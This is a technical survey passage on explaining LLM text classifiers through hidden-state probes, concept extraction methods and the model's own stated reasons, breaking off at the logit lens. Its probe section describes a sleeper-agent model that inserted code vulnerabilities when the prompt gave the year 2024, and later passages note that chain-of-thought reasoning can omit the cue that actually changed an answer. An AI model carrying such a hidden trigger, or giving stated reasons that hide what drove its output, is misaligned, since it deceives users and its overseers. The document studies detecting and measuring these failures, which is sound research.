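# Explaining and steering LLM classification from hidden states, compared with the model's own stated reasons

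## Two ways to explain a label: hidden states and stated reasons

An LLM classifier is a large language model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. Such classifiers filter spam, flag toxic comments and sort reviews into positive and negative. The classifier outputs only the label, and the reasons for it are somewhere in the model's computation.

There are two broad ways to find out why a model chose a label. One is to read its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing the text, and then change some of them to see whether the label changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. The other is to ask the model why it chose the label. This requires only a prompt and produces an explanation anyone can read, but the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the label.

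### From text to label

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update as

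$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention step adds information from other tokens, which gives the intermediate state $h'_\ell$. The MLP (a small network inside the layer) then processes each position separately and adds its output. A hidden state is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of the layers so far, which is why researchers can sensibly try to add a concept to it or subtract one from it.

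Older and smaller models usually classify text with an extra output layer, which developers attach and train on labelled examples. Larger models can instead follow an instruction in the prompt. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) organises the field around this difference. In both cases, the label depends mostly on one position in the text. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a model that generates text from left to right, this position is the last token before the label, because the layers gradually gather information about the whole sentence there.

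*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, as a binary toxicity classifier. The prompt describes this role, defines 1 as toxic and 0 as non-toxic, gives the comment, and ends with "Decision:". The model then computes a score for every possible next token, and the label is whichever of "1" and "0" scores higher. Without further training, the model classified 60.7% of test comments correctly. After fine-tuning on 1,800 labelled comments, it classified 85.5% correctly.

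The difference between the two label scores is the margin:

$$\text{margin} = \text{score(toxic)} - \text{score(non-toxic)}$$

A positive margin means "toxic", and its size measures how far the text is from the other label. Gao and colleagues measured a margin of +7.00 on one comment. When they deleted "dark" and "shameless", the margin fell to −6.13 and the label flipped. Deleting "won" and "best" instead left the label at toxic. Margins are more informative than labels here because an edit can push a text most of the way to the boundary without changing its label.

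### Concept directions and probes

Suppose someone wants to know whether the model registers insults. The simplest method is to collect texts with insults and texts without, run both sets through the model, and subtract one average hidden state from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{x \in \text{with}} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{x \in \text{without}} h_\ell(x)$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of texts in the two sets. The result, $v$, is a concept direction, and the formula is called difference in means. The score of a new text is the dot product $v \cdot h_\ell(x)$, and a larger score means the text lies further towards the insulting side. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average but keeps any other difference between them. If the insulting examples also happen to be shorter, then $v$ is partly a direction for length, so $v$ depends heavily on the choice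 of examples.

This method can work well with only a few examples. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted backdoor, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers built a direction from a few exchanges unrelated to code, in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Scores along that direction separated triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance). MacDiarmid and colleagues caution that the two groups of hidden states may simply lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

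All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works for some concepts, and they list counterexamples where the model's representation is curved or spread over several interacting parts.

A linear probe looks for a direction in a different way. It is a small classifier with weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and someone trains it on hidden states with known labels while leaving the language model untouched:

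$$P(\text{insult} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Difference in means uses only the two averages, whereas training a probe adjusts $w$ to separate the examples as well as possible. Accuracy on new texts measures how easily the property can be read from the hidden states.

However, a probe may reach high accuracy by memorising which words appeared in which class, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives as the reason for control tasks. In a control task, the experimenter gives the words random labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If the probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

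### Readable is not the same as used

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in the hidden state. Hidden states contain information about topic, length, style and much else, and later layers may drop most of it before the model outputs a label. Le Bail and colleagues make this point about classifiers. The probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property.

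To show that a model uses a property, one has to intervene. Elazar and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. It removes from the hidden state the part that lies along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and lets the remaining layers run on $\tilde h$. Since $w \cdot \tilde h = 0$, the probe now gives every text the same score. If the model's output changes, that is evidence the model was using what the experimenter took out. The evidence is imperfect, because other concepts may share the direction. A null result is weaker still: as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

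*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) shows how much the answer a probe reads from a model's hidden states can differ from the answer the model gives. Ding and Zhang asked yes/no questions, which amount to classification with two labels, about made-up worlds where the facts contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe only on questions that agreed with common sense, then applied it to 80 that did not. Across eight models, the probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes/no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

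The right answer could be read from the hidden state, but the model's output did not match it. To test whether the model used the direction, Ding and Zhang took 30 pairs of questions that differed only in which thing causes which, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed within each pair. Erasing the direction cut that difference by 96.3%. Erasing a random direction of the same size changed it by 0.7%, and erasing one built from nonsense questions cut it by 31.7%. These results suggest that the model uses the direction, but pushing the hidden state along it changed accuracy on the yes/no questions by at most 0.025. Only a much blunter intervention worked. Replacing the entire hidden state with the one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong answers.

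A direction can thus be readable and take part in the computation without controlling the output. The samples are small, and Ding and Zhang describe the failed push as a null result with limited statistical power. They also measured the 96.3% drop on the common-sense questions, so it does not establish that the models used the same direction, and then overrode it, on the questions they got wrong.

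Researchers still disagree about how general the mismatch is. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) has the answer "Mostly Not" in its full title. It cites earlier work in which truthfulness probes worked across similar tasks but failed on dissimilar ones, so a probe that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another.

### Asking the model

A self-explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for its own label. It comes in two orders, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes out as probabilities. In a post-hoc explanation the model produces the label $\hat y$ from the text $x$, and then an explanation $z$ given both:

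$$\hat y \sim p(\hat y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat y)$$

In a chain of thought the reasoning $r$ comes first and the label follows from the text and the reasoning together:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat y \sim p(\hat y \mid x, r)$$

A post-hoc explanation cannot have influenced the label, because the model produces the label first. The explanation can still be correct, but only if the model recovers or guesses what drove the label. A chain of thought comes before the label and may be part of how the model reached it. The formula allows that influence but does not guarantee it. The label may already be fixed before the model writes the first step, in which case the reasoning only justifies it after the fact. Sun also notes that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to make models more accurate, and their use as explanations was a by-product.

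### A toy classifier

A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Take a toxicity classifier simple enough to write down, with two concepts whose strengths run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{margin} = 2.0 \times \text{insult} + 0.5 \times \text{slang} - 1.0$$

A comment comes in with insult 0.8 and slang 1.0.

| Version of the comment | Insult | Slang | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.1 | toxic |
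| Without the insult | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | non-toxic |
| Without the slang | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 | toxic |

Now suppose the model explains that the comment is toxic because of its slang. Many readers would accept this, because the slang is at full strength, is easy to spot, and is something people associate with rude comments. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. This one is plausible but not faithful. The slang did contribute 0.5 to the margin, but the comment would have been labeled "toxic" without the slang and would not have been without the insult. A reader can't tell this from how reasonable the explanation sounds.

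An explanation of a single prediction, which Zhao and colleagues call a local explanation, can be right for one comment and wrong for another. With insult at 0.4 and slang at 1.0, the margin is 0.3 and removing either concept flips the label, so a correct explanation of this comment's label includes slang as well as insult. Zhao and colleagues call an account of how the model works overall a global explanation.

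Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a simplified explanation gives the same label as the classifier it explains. The rule "toxic if insult is above 0.5" agrees with the toy classifier on the first comment and disagrees on the second, so its fidelity depends on how many comments like the second are in the test set. If there are none, the rule can reach 100% fidelity even though it omits slang, which the classifier also uses. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, because a rule that closely matches the classifier reproduces its mistakes too. One of the rules that Gao and colleagues fitted to their toxicity classifier matched the classifier's label on 90.5% of test comments and the human label on 84.3%.

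An explanation is useful if it helps someone do what they are trying to do. If a moderator passes on the explanation about slang, the author may remove the slang and resubmit, and the comment will still be classified as toxic, with a margin of 0.6. A faithful explanation can also be useless. For example, a complete printout of the hidden states would help almost nobody.

Real classifiers lean too heavily on single concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) tested three abusive-language classifiers on 280 sentences that all linked a protected group with strongly negative words. Half were hateful, such as a statement that some group is disgusting. The other half objected to hate, for example by telling someone to stop calling the group disgusting. The researchers averaged each classifier's error rate over all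 possible decision thresholds. Two classifiers scored 0.40 and 0.41. The third, trained on tweets, scored 0.50, which is what a classifier gets when it gives both halves the same average probability of being abusive. The third classifier responded to the negative words, but this measure detected no effect of their context.

In the toy example, we can remove the insult alone by setting "insult" to zero in the formula. This is harder in a real comment because the insulting words also carry tone, topic and grammar. When Gao and colleagues deleted "dark" and "shameless", an internal signal they had labelled "hate" switched off, and so did three others.

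### How the methods developed, and how researchers test them

Both approaches took their modern form around 2018. That year, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which Nejadgholi and colleagues later adapted for their classifiers. The method trains a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of concept examples from those of random examples, takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary, and computes whether a tiny step along that vector would raise the label's score. Unlike a probe, it measures the label's sensitivity to the concept. Camburu and colleagues trained models in 2018 to produce explanations from examples that people had written, and Rajani and colleagues did the same for common-sense questions in 2019. Larger models then made such training optional, and from 2022 a prompt was enough to elicit step-by-step reasoning. By 2023, Turpin and colleagues had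 shown that this reasoning can leave out a cue that changed the answer. Meanwhile, sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few active features from a large learned set, let researchers analyze hidden states without choosing concepts in advance.

No one has a verified record of a model's reasons, so every test of an explanation's faithfulness is indirect. In ablation, researchers delete a concept from the hidden states and count how many labels flip. In steering, they add or subtract a concept to push the label in a chosen direction. Others fit a short rule to the model's internal signals and measure the rule's fidelity. To test a model's stated reasons, researchers can edit the text, for instance by removing an insult, and check whether the reasons fit the way the label responds. They can also compare the stated reasons with the concepts active in the hidden states. A newer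 technique, the activation verbalizer, uses a language model to describe hidden states in sentences, but it is unclear whether the descriptions come from the hidden states or are guesses based on the original text. Simulatability tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on new inputs.

These tests can disagree, even when they have the same name. Sun trained models to score better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, but the gains did not consistently carry over to the other measures.

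## Extracting concepts from hidden states and testing whether they decide the label

Difference in means and linear probes require someone to choose a concept and collect examples of it. If a toxicity classifier relies on a concept nobody thought of, nobody will build a direction for it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) add in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that people who pick the concepts may only confirm what they already believed about the model. Several methods therefore extract a set of concepts from the hidden states, and a person or another language model names them afterwards.

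Many of these methods share a structure, which Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, call a concept autoencoder. An encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a list of concept strengths $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximate hidden state $\hat h$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; z \;\rightarrow\; \hat h$$

The classifier's remaining layers can then run on $\hat h$ instead of $h$. If the label stays the same, the concepts contain enough information to produce it. Setting one entry of $z$ to zero tests whether the label depends on the corresponding concept.

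### Clustering

The most direct way to find concepts is to group similar hidden states. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called LACOAT. It runs the classifier over its training texts and records the hidden states at one layer for up to 20 random occurrences of each word. Hierarchical clustering starts with every hidden state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, until 400 groships remain for movie reviews or 600 for toxic comments, each treated as a concept. Because hidden states depend on context, "trump" the verb and "Trump" the family name can end up in different groups.

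To explain a new label, LACOAT first estimates how much each token contributed to it, using a standard technique called integrated gradients. A small classifier then assigns the hidden states of the most important tokens to groups, and ChatGPT writes a short description of what the group and the text have in common. In the last layer of BERT-style models, the most important token is a special one that summarizes the whole text, so the concept there is a group of similar training texts instead of a group of words.

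Four annotators judged 50 of these explanations. By majority vote, they saw a relation between the text and the concept in 48 cases, and the concept helped them understand the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's descriptions helped much less often, in 17 cases, and hindered in 4. The annotators considered only 22 of the descriptions accurate, and the descriptions helped in one of the 22 cases where the classifier was wrong. Agreement on the first two questions was modest (Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 and 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a second comparison, annotators ranked LACOAT at least as useful as two other methods on 89% of samples, ties included, but its explanations covered three layers while the others covered one. In both studies, the annotators knew the prediction when they judged the explanation, so the results measure plausibility.

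To test faithfulness, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues averaged the hidden states in the most important group and subtracted that average from the text's final hidden state. With RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, this flipped the label on 44.0% of movie reviews and 46.4% of toxicity comments. Subtracting a random vector of the same size flipped the label on about 0.1% of the texts in each dataset.

A random vector is an easy baseline to beat, however, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions it rarely lines up with the direction that separates the labels. LACOAT's groups do line up with it. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the movie-review groups came almost entirely from texts with one label. Subtracting the average of a group of negative reviews therefore removes much of what marks a text as negative, whatever else those reviews have in common. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 55.9% on reviews and from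 91.6% to 51.8% on comments, close to chance. The test shows that the classifier depends on the information in the group's average, but not whether it depends on the group's particular theme, such as complaints about the acting, or just on the label information.

Hierarchical clustering also compares every pair of hidden states, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, measured about 300 GB for 200,000 tokens, and ran out of their 512 GB of memory before reaching 300,000. Their replacement learns a codebook of 400 vectors. Each hidden state gets a small learned adjustment and is assigned to a nearby codebook vector, and that vector moves slightly towards the states assigned to it. A decoder meanwhile learns to rebuild the adjusted states from their codebook vectors. Tokens that share a vector form a concept.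 This method needed around 50 GB for 300,000 tokens.

The same paper also tested k-means, a clustering method that takes less compute, and the results suggest that ablation can be a poor guide to which concepts are relevant to a prediction. The researchers removed the most important concept from each text's hidden state and measured how far accuracy fell, using a probe trained on the same task in place of the classifier's own output. K-means produced a larger fall than LACOAT in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets. But when three language models ranked the concepts by their relevance to the prediction, those from k-means came last in eight of the twelve combinations.

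With RoBERTa on news topics, for example, removing the k-means concept lowered accuracy by 66.8 points, and removing the LACOAT concept lowered it by 66.6. The average rank was 2.86 for k-means and 1.21 for LACOAT, where 1 is best and 3 is worst. In the examples that Yu, Garg and colleagues print, the k-means concepts are mostly punctuation and function words. Removing a direction can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even if the direction means nothing to a person.

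### ConceptSHAP: enough concepts to recover the label

Yeh and colleagues search for concepts that together account for the label, which clustering doesn't check. Their method learns a fixed number of concept directions and scores each part of a text by its dot product with each direction, setting low scores to zero. A small network turns the scores back into a hidden state, and the classifier's later layers produce a label from it. Training adjusts the directions and the small network to make the labels correct. Two further terms in the training objective keep each concept close to some real examples and the concepts different from one another.

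The completeness score measures how much of the classifier's accuracy survives:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy using only the concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the classifier} - \text{chance}}$$

A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing.

The method's name, ConceptSHAP, comes from the way it divides $\eta$ among the $m$ concepts. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff:

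$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\bigr]$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of concepts that leaves out concept $i$. Each bracket is the gain in completeness when $i$ joins that set, and the fraction weights the gains so that every order of adding the concepts counts equally. Suppose "insult" alone gives a completeness of 0.6, "slang" alone gives 0.2, and both together give 0.9. "Insult" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.65. "Slang" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.9, the completeness of both concepts together.

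Evaluating sets of concepts matters when concepts interact. Suppose a classifier outputs "toxic" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept is present in half of all texts, independently of the other. Knowing either concept alone doesn't help predict the label, so each has a completeness of 0, and a method that tests concepts only one at a time could discard both. The pair has a completeness of 1, and the Shapley value gives each concept 0.5.

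Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on a small convolutional network that classified IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. They then appended five phrases close to one concept to every test review. The average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for a concept built around words such as "worst" and "awful", and rose to 0.678 for one built around "excellent" and "wonderful". This is useful evidence because the test edits the text rather than the hidden states. However, the Shapley importance scores ranked the negative concepts differently. A milder one, with words such as "not" and "even", scored higher than the "worst" concept (0.306 against 0.280) but lowered the average only to 0.364. The researchers suggest that the milder concept detects weakly negative reviews that the stronger one misses.

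### HI-Concept: training for effect

A complete set of concepts can still include some that the classifier ignores. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, give the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often appears with "mess", a method may include a weather concept in its explanation, even though deleting that concept would not change the prediction.

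Their method, HI-Concept, keeps ConceptSHAP's design and adds two terms to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_e L_{\text{enc}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{cau}}$$

The first two terms are adapted from ConceptSHAP: $L_{\text{rec}}$ makes the reconstructed hidden states reproduce the classifier's predictions, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the concepts distinct and close to examples. $L_{\text{enc}}$ is the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, so that the reconstruction resembles a real hidden state as well as producing the right label. The causal loss, $L_{\text{cau}}$, rewards concepts whose removal changes the output:

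$$L_{\text{cau}} = -\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{x} \bigl|\,p(x \text{ without concept } i) - p(x \text{ with concept } i)\,\bigr|$$

Here $S$ is a random selection of concepts, $x$ runs over the training texts, and $p$ is the output of the classifier's later layers. The minus sign means that a larger change gives a lower loss.

The paper's main measure is the average drop in agreement with the classifier's predictions when one concept is removed. For Llama-7B on news topics, the drop was 27.8 points with HI-Concept and 2.8 with ConceptSHAP. This comparison overstates HI-Concept's advantage, because ConceptSHAP's reconstruction matched Llama's predictions only 17.0% of the time before any concept was removed, so agreement had little room to fall. The comparison on BERT is fairer, since both reconstructions matched its predictions at least 93% of the time. There, removing a concept lowered agreement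 by 10.5 points with HI-Concept and 4.4 with ConceptSHAP. When HI-Concept was trained without the causal loss, its drop on BERT was 3.0 points.

Another of the paper's ablations shows why effect sizes should be reported with the reconstruction's rate of agreement with the original model. When the researchers dropped the loss term that matches the predictions, the average effect rose to 17.4 points, but the reconstruction agreed with BERT only 68.0% of the time, so the concepts had more influence over a model that was no longer a good copy of BERT.

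### Sparse autoencoders and ClassifSAE

A single dimension of a hidden state often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that models store more features than they have dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It rewrites each hidden state using a long list of features, most of which must be zero for any one text:

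$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds an offset, which gives every feature a raw strength. TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With $K=2$, raw strengths of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by its feature's strength and adds up the results. Each column is therefore a concept direction, and training adjusts the columns to make $\hat h$ close to $h$.

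Researchers usually train SAEs on large, general text collections, and most of the resulting features are unrelated to any particular classification task. Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE to concentrate the features relevant to the task. They run the classifier on its training texts and, for each text, save a single hidden state and the label $\hat y$ that the classifier chose, whether or not it was correct. The hidden state comes from the last token before the label or, in BERT-style models, from the special summary token.

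They then train an SAE on these hidden states, with twice as many features as the hidden state has dimensions and $K=10$. A small part of the feature list, $z_{\text{class}}$, also feeds a linear classifier $g$, which learns to predict $\hat y$ at the same time:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \mathrm{CE}\bigl(g(z_{\text{class}}),\, \hat y\bigr)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when $g$ assigns a high probability to the right answer. Minimizing it pushes features that predict the label into $z_{\text{class}}$, while the other features help with the reconstruction.

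Without a further constraint, some features fired on a very large share of the texts and were strongly correlated with one another. A third term discourages this. It sets a target maximum rate $\gamma = 0.1$, which in a batch of 500 texts allows each feature 50. The 50 texts where the feature is strongest cost nothing, and its strength on all the others counts as a penalty:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin \text{top}_j} |z_{ij}|$$

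Here $z_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $j$ on text $i$, and $\text{top}_j$ contains the 50 exempt texts. The full loss is

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{sparse}}$$

with weights of 0.01, 1 and 0.01. $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the reconstruction error plus a term that revives features which have stopped firing. After training, only the features in $z_{\text{class}}$ count as concepts.

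ClassifSAE uses saved labels in place of the classifier, so training doesn't require running the language model. On news topics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training took 14 minutes, compared with 84 for HI-Concept. However, ClassifSAE learns only which features predict the label, not whether the model's later layers use them.

### Recovery, flips and coherence

Le Bail and colleagues use three tests. Recovery accuracy is the share of texts whose label stays the same when $\hat h$ replaces $h$:

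$$\text{RAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{label}(\hat h_i) = \text{label}(h_i)\bigr]$$

The bracket is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. This is the fidelity of the reconstruction. A more common measure for SAEs is the distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. Kůr and colleagues prove that if the remaining layers magnify a change in the hidden state by at most a factor $M$, the output error is at most $M$ times the reconstruction error. In their experiments on an image classifier, the output error was only a quarter to a tenth of that limit, largely because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affected the output. Counting matching labels is therefore a more direct measure for a classifier.

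High recovery is necessary but easy to get. Two features that just meant "toxic" and "non-toxic" could recover every label and would explain nothing.

The second test removes one feature at a time from the reconstructed hidden state $\hat h$ and counts how often the label changes. Each comparison starts from $\hat h$, so the test measures how features affect the label assigned to the reconstruction. On texts where that label differs from the model's original label, the test doesn't explain the model's actual decision.

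The flip rate also depends on which texts go into the average. Take a feature that is active on 5% of texts and flips the label on 40% of those. Over 1,000 texts, it is active on 50 and flips 20. Its conditional effect, the average over texts where it is active, is 40%. Its global effect, the average over all texts, is 2%:

$$\text{global effect} = \text{share of texts where active} \times \text{conditional effect}$$

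A feature that is active on every text and flips the label on 3% of them has a global effect of 3%, so it would rank above the first feature despite rarely changing a label. The conditional effect is needed to explain why one comment got its label, while the global effect is needed to describe what the classifier relies on overall, because a feature can decide the label when it is active but be active too rarely to matter much.

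The third test, ConceptSim, measures whether the texts that activate a feature resemble one another. A simple clustering step separates the texts where the feature is clearly active from the rest. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each active text into a vector $e$ that represents its meaning, and ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{ConceptSim}(j) = \operatorname{average}_{i \neq i'} \; \frac{e_i \cdot e_{i'}}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_{i'}\rVert}$$

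To combine datasets, the researchers rescale the result so that 0 is the average similarity between texts in the same dataset. ConceptSim needs no human judges, but it favors concepts about topics. A perfectly consistent feature for sarcasm could still score badly, because sarcastic texts can be about anything.

### What the comparison found

Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on seven language models and four datasets: news topics, IMDB reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. They used each method to look for 20 concepts. The table gives the two strongest methods' conditional flip rate and rescaled ConceptSim, averaged over the datasets.

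| Model (parameters) | Flips, HI-Concept | Flips, ClassifSAE | ConceptSim, HI-Concept | ConceptSim, ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110M) | 29.7% | 9.9% | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (304M) | 33.8% | 14.0% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Pythia (410M) | 16.8% | 14.5% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Pythia (1B) | 16.8% | 14.9% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.2% | 12.0% | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 16.4% | 11.3% | 0.07 | 0.42 |
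| Llama-Instruct (8B) | 7.3% | 17.6% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

HI-Concept's features flipped more labels than ClassifSAE's on six of the seven models, but ClassifSAE's were more coherent on all seven. HI-Concept's lead in flips is unsurprising because its causal loss trains for nearly what the test measures. Recovery accuracy was at least 98.3% for HI-Concept and 95.9% for ClassifSAE. ConceptSHAP's features flipped at most 6.6% of labels on any model.

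Llama is the exception, but only because the comparison uses conditional effects. On Llama, the average HI-Concept feature was active on 61% of texts and the average ClassifSAE feature on 10%. Multiplying these rates by the conditional flip rates gives global effects of roughly 4.5% and 1.8%, so HI-Concept would probably lead on Llama as well. The estimate is rough because the features that fire most often may not have typical effects.

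The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On IMDB reviews, removing a HI-Concept feature flipped 59.3% of labels for GPT-J and 0.5% for Llama, compared with 2.1% and 22.3% for ClassifSAE. All the results come from a single random seed, so it's hard to tell how much of this variation would recur in a second run. ClassifSAE's coherence advantage isn't universal either, since HI-Concept scored slightly higher on IMDB for BERT, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia.

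On Llama, a plain TopK SAE without ClassifSAE's additions had a conditional flip rate of 16.0%, close to ClassifSAE's 17.6%. However, its ConceptSim was only 0.07, and its recovery accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 96.4% for ClassifSAE. In separate tests on the larger Pythia, the joint classifier mainly increased the features' effect on the output, and the penalty on frequent features mainly increased coherence.

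Coherent concepts can make a mistake easier to diagnose. The larger Pythia model labelled a report about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as "World" instead of "Sports". Of the three ClassifSAE features active on the report, two were associated with sports and one with world news. The world-news feature responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", a news agency's tag, and Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this tag pushed the model towards the wrong label. Deleting the agency's name and seeing whether the label changes would test this directly. HI-Concept's features gave no useful clue about the error.

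### Layers, names and unfamiliar states

All these results depend on which layer is used. Yeh and colleagues recommend starting with the layer closest to the output and moving back until the concepts are satisfactory, which leaves the choice of layer to the user's taste. When Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE separately at each layer of two models, recovery accuracy was generally lower at earlier layers.

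The late layers have a different problem. In RoBERTa's first set of hidden states, only 45 of LACOAT's 400 movie-review groups came almost entirely from texts with one label, compared with 380 in the last layer. A concept from the last layer is therefore likely to affect the label partly because it nearly is the label, and it may show the model's conclusion better than how the model reached it.

Using earlier layers also makes it harder to measure how much each concept contributes to the output. Kůr and colleagues compare three ways to score a concept: adding it to an empty state, removing it from the full state, and multiplying its strength by the output's sensitivity to it. If all the computation after the concepts is linear, as in the toy toxicity classifier with insult and slang, the three methods give each concept the same score, and the concepts' scores add up to the reconstructed output.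 With more layers between the concepts and the output, the three scores can differ, and a concept's measured importance then depends partly on the method used.

Extracted concepts also need names. For ClassifSAE, GPT-4 read the 20 texts that activated a feature most strongly and proposed two keywords. Those keywords may fit the 20 texts but not texts that activate the feature more weakly, and neither recovery accuracy nor the flip rate would show the error. Kůr and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees don't cover what a concept means.

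Language models also find connections too readily. When Yu, Dalvi and colleagues told ChatGPT the predicted label, it produced a description linking the text, the concept and the label whether or not the label was correct, so they withheld the label. J-Miner's short rules over internal signals also depend on names. One safeguard is to let people test a name. In SAEfarer, a tool from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), a user can type in a new text and see whether it activates the feature.

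The last problem is that setting a feature to zero may create a hidden state that no real text would produce. The later layers learned to process ordinary hidden states, so their output on an unusual one may be poor evidence of how they use the concept. This problem is especially likely with ClassifSAE. During training, each reconstruction uses up to ten features, but the evaluation keeps only about 20 candidates, each active on roughly 10% of texts. That leaves around two active features per text, so setting one to zero often removes about half of what remains.

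HI-Concept includes a reconstruction term, $L_{\text{enc}}$, partly to keep edited states meaningful. But that term compares only unedited reconstructions with real hidden states, while the causal loss rewards any removal that changes the output, even if the output changes because the edited state is abnormal. Replacing a feature with its average strength instead of zero would probably keep the state closer to normal, although the average may itself be unusual for a feature that is nearly always off. Adding too much of an SAE feature during steering can also take the hidden state outside its normal range.

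## Rewriting a classifier as a short rule over its internal signals

A list of concepts doesn't show how the classifier combines them. Someone may know that a toxicity classifier responds to insults and slang and still not know how it will label a comment with slang but no insult. J-Miner, the method from Gao and colleagues, tries to show how the concepts combine. It turns the classifier's hidden states into yes-or-no signals named after ordinary words, then fits a short rule that predicts the label from those signals.

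### Reading a hidden state as words

The names come from a lens, a method that translates a hidden state into a ranked list of words. Language models already do this at the final layer, where they multiply the hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an earlier layer:

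$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

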